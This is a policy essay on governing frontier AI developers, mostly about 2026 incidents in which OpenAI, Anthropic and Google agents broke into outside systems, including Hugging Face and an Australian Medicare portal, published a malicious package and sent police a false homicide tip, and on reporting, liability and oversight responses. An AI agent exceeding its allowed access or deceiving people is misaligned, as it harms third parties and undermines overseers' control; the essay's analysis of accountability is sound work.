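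Public rules would have helped most in June. Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and Commerce would have had to explain why a minor finding justified cutting off a whole model. But the letter proposes no standard of its own, and Congress may struggle to write one that stays useful as models change. Congress could instead set the procedure by law and let an agency update the technical tests. For example, an emergency order might lapse after ten days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. The letter doesn't cover the Pentagon's ban.

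The White House Accord of September relies on promises instead of legal duties. The six signatories can bring in auditors and set up board reviews long before Congress passes a law. But the government cannot go to court if a company breaks a commitment, and the published commitments don't protect companies from another order like the one in June. The Accord also doesn't settle what a company owes the military.

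Independent auditors could provide the technical judgment that was missing in June, from someone who was neither selling the model nor restricting it. They would need access to the model at short notice and permission to report a serious danger to the government. OpenAI supported annual audits in an October letter to California's governor, according to Broadband Breakfast, but these would be too infrequent when developers release new models every few months. A public body could choose the auditors and charge developers for the audits, so that a company could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding.

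Auditors cannot decide political questions, such as how much risk the public should accept or whether the military may use a model to select targets. Congress could settle the question behind the Pentagon dispute by setting legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military would then know its limits in advance, whichever supplier it used, and companies would no longer have to enforce them through their terms of sale.

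Public ownership would remove the profit motive, but it would be expensive. At its stock market debut, Anthropic was worth about twice what the United States spends on defence in a year, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Researchers who did not want to work for the state could leave. The government would also have to buy OpenAI, Google's AI business and others to control the frontier, and it would still have no control over Chinese developers.

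A smaller stake might give the government some influence for less money. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions without owning the company. A golden share in a developer could include a veto over releases. But an official who held it could also use it to demand that the company remove limits on surveillance, and the company would have much less room to refuse than Anthropic had in February.

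A publicly owned laboratory that built its own models would avoid some of these problems. It could supply the military on the government's terms and give independent testers something to compare with companies' claims. But it would need more computing power and staff than any government laboratory has yet devoted to a frontier model, and the government would still need a law to prevent private developers from releasing dangerous models.

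## Who answers when a developer's own AI does the hacking?

Washington's disputes with Anthropic were about harm that a model might do. In the same months, AI agents that developers were training or testing broke into outside organisations without anyone intending it. Because the intruder was the developer's own software, governments asked when the company had found out, whom it should have told and who should pay.

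### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a security test took part. The incident also affected a customer account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably behind it. A duty to report known incidents quickly would not have helped Hugging Face, because it knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

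OpenAI knew before the Australian government did that one of its internal AI agents had got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. The agent, which was assigned to research medical spending, got into the portal on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and written a small test file to the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

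OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The time between intrusion and notice is usually given as 84 days, which is off by a day because it mixes American and Australian dates. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for nearly eight weeks of that time, then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

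The email went to an address for the public to report security flaws. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia could have been quicker, but a company telling a government about its own break-in could also be expected to call someone senior. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weak source that reposts other outlets' reports, says that OpenAI had such a contact, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister about a week earlier. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, and the following month it conceded to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

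### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by their agents between July and October, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The executive puts the real number above 80 but does not list the cases. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

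Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. One model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. On 18 July another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and nobody caught it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

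Victims can lose evidence during these delays. TechRadar points out that many companies delete their security logs after 90 days. A victim who hears about a break-in on day 84 has less than a week to save the first day's records, and one who hears after four months may have nothing left to examine. That victim then has to rely on the developer's account of what the agent did.

### What the October guidance adds

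On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on "SI control incidents", which covers events like these. National Law Review explains that in an ordinary cyber incident a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both. The Medicare intrusion was a cyber incident for Services Australia and a control incident for OpenAI, and each held records that the other needed.

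The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Before it entered the Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. If it had stopped there, the attempt would probably have counted at least as a near-miss, which OpenAI could have reported even though nobody had lost any data. Airlines have learned a great deal from near-miss reports. In the United States, pilots send these reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

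Under the guidance, an incident counts only if the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the result counts as instructed. This makes sense for assigning blame, because there is an attacker to pursue, but the victim suffers the same damage either way.

Anthropic's tests are harder to classify. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions has arguably done what it was told, and people made the mistake. The guidance lists exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, so the agencies probably meant to cover some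 cases like this, but a developer could argue that this one falls outside the definition.

Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it passed through to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the response. After meeting any legal duties, they should report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

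All of this is voluntary. A developer decides whether an action was "significant" and faces no penalty for not disclosing it. OpenAI could argue that even its Medicare email came as early as was feasible, since the phrase doesn't specify a number of days. The guidance also offers little to victims, most of whom do not train AI models and are not its intended readers.

The guidance may still carry some weight in court. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect judges and insurers to treat its practices as a benchmark for reasonable care, although the agencies say the document is not legal guidance. The same lawyers advise companies to have their counsel direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential. Confidentiality may protect a developer in a lawsuit, but it gives the developer a reason to withhold the kind of account the guidance asks it to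 share.

### Is it a crime if nobody meant to do it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American computer-crime law, punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors cannot charge a program, and a company's guilt normally depends on what its employees did and intended. No OpenAI employee is known to have wanted an agent to enter Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, and running a test carelessly does not amount to intending a break-in.

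A prosecutor could argue that people intend a result if they know it is practically certain to follow. This argument would be weak against a developer whose agent escaped for the first time. It would be stronger against a company that had already seen agents leave a test and then repeated the test with the same controls, but even that company would have known only of a risk, which falls short of practical certainty.

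The evidence HeadTopics gives does not establish its claim that the Medicare intrusion broke no current Australian law. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether there was one. The government had doubts about the law from the start. The *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the incident, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) published on 24 September, include the question of whether existing offences and penalties are sufficient.

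The review proposed that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that managers knew. Under a similar offence for AI, a court hearing the Medicare case would examine how well OpenAI contained and monitored its agent, and would not need to find that anyone intended the break-in.

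Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the intrusion would have broken such a law. He has described the intrusion's effect on personal privacy as minor, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because, he argues, the companies are too rich for fines to matter. He is right about fixed fines, but fines can also rise with a company's revenue, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

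### Who pays, and what if a contractor ran the test?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, but only someone who has violated it, so a victim would again have to show intent. The Act does not allow claims for negligently designed software. An American victim would therefore mostly have to rely on state negligence law and show that the developer's carelessness caused a loss. Many state courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which include much of what a company spends investigating a break-in.

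Public Citizen argues that OpenAI is responsible because it decided what the system could do, designed the test, set the agents' objectives and chose the safeguards. Control is a better basis than intent for deciding who pays, because Hugging Face had no say in those choices and a developer that expects to pay for escapes has a reason to spend more on preventing them. The same reasoning would support making developers pay even when they were careful, much as American law does for companies that blast rock near other people's property, but it is not a reason to punish anyone at a careful company.

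When an outside firm runs the test, as in the Anthropic case, the developer shares control with that firm. American law generally does not hold a company liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it makes exceptions for unusually dangerous work and for a company that keeps control over how the contractor does the job. A test of a model's hacking skills might fit either exception. If the outside firm had agreed to isolate the machines and failed to, it could be liable too. A contract can settle how the two firms share the cost, but it cannot take away the victim's right to sue either of them. A government body may also run the test, as UK AISI did in July when models acted against real people during its evaluations.

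Existing contracts often leave this unclear. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities. NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a section on harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Better contract terms would help developers and their suppliers, but Services Australia had no contract for the test that reached its server.

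### Did OpenAI have to tell Australia?

A developer whose AI breaks into another organisation's systems probably has no legal duty to tell the government. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that telling the government was at their discretion. Most reporting laws, including the US rule that CISA is finishing, require the organisation that was broken into to report it. These laws are based on the assumption that the victim knows about the break-in and that the intruder will not report it. In the Medicare case, the AI's developer knew about the break-in before the victim did.

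Newer AI laws do require developers to report some incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay, though a break-in at a statistics portal might not qualify as serious. Neither law requires a developer to inform a government elsewhere. International law generally doesn't hold a state responsible for a private company's conduct unless the state directed or controlled it.

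Australia intends to change this. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. National AI standards due by the end of the year are supposed to specify how companies should give notice, and a bill in 2027 would create a regulator that can impose penalties. The government has not said what the reporting deadline will be.

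The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. A 72-hour limit that began when OpenAI recorded the Medicare intrusion would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email but still eight weeks after the break-in. A company that never searched its old logs would have had nothing to report, so a deadline works best together with a duty to monitor agents and check past runs.

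Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The review therefore asks the government to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near-misses, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials may use what a hacked company tells them. If such protection covered the break-in as well as the report, a careless developer could escape all consequences by reporting it. A better arrangement would keep the report from being used as evidence, reduce penalties for developers that report promptly, and punish deliberate delay.

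### Letters, subpoenas and hearings

American advocacy groups asked for official investigations within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 14 other signatories, most of them from other organisations, urged Trump to open one with the help of independent auditors, and wrote that OpenAI had "diligently reported" the incident. The next day several of the same groups signed Public Citizen's letter to Congress, which pointed out that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion for a week. Both descriptions may be fair, since OpenAI could have reported the intrusion promptly once it noticed. But less than two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion, which it then kept from Australia for a month.

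Public Citizen also wanted Congress to write binding standards. Its letter weakens the case by treating the Hugging Face incident as the same kind of failure as an earlier hacking campaign that used Claude. People directed the earlier campaign, so ordinary criminal law already covers what they did.

Two outside AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face case in August, but they had no official power to demand records from OpenAI. In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the company over the breach. A Senate inquiry can produce documents, hearings and public embarrassment, but it cannot impose a penalty.

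The Federal Trade Commission can do more. It opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and requires the companies to hand over records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. Its own power is to make them testify to its investigators, although CBS News writes that the questioning could mean testimony before Congress.

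Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts. The law behind it suits these incidents better than computer-crime law because a practice can be unfair even if nobody intended harm. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC would still have to show harm to consumers, but the known victims are mainly companies and government bodies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, with fines for breaking it.

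In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct an agent in a cybersecurity test and the test ends in a hack. That would cover the Hugging Face case and probably Anthropic's misconfigured tests, but not the Medicare portal case, because that agent was researching health spending and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

In Australia, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology before a joint parliamentary committee in October and supported mandatory reporting. He said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model misused the internet. In early advice to Albanese, the committee recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety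 checks of AI companies* (2026). This would give Australia some leverage over companies that want to build there, but none over models trained in other countries.

| Demand or inquiry | Latest known step | Can it punish a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to Trump and Congress | Sent on 30 and 31 July | No |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry | Opened in early September | No |
| FTC investigation | Civil subpoenas in mid-October | Yes, mainly through orders |
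| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Early advice on 12 October | No |
| Australian rapid review | Government accepted it on 10 November, bill due in 2027 | No, but the planned regulator could |
| Super Intelligence Force's review of how the government learns of hacks | Report due around 1 February 2027 | No power announced |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed this for AI companies in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The companies can still withdraw these promises, which are separate from the external audits that September's White House accord provides for. An evaluator on site can see an incident as staff deal with it, whereas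 an auditor may check a company's controls once a year.

The Australian committee took up the same idea in October, but wanted the government to place the experts in the companies and have them report safety findings and incidents. Staff have less reason to be guarded with an evaluator their company chose, so that evaluator may get better access. Companies would find it harder to dismiss a government's evaluator over an unwelcome report, though American developers may not want a foreign official to see unreleased models. The FTC reportedly plans to request information from METR as well. If investigators can obtain what evaluators learn, companies may show evaluators less, unless the law guarantees their access.

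In the Medicare case, an evaluator who could read OpenAI's incident records on 12 August could have warned Services Australia four weeks earlier. But a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's permission to speak could have prevented that warning. Evaluators need the right to tell a victim and its government about a break-in without the developer's consent, perhaps after giving the developer a day or two to do so itself.
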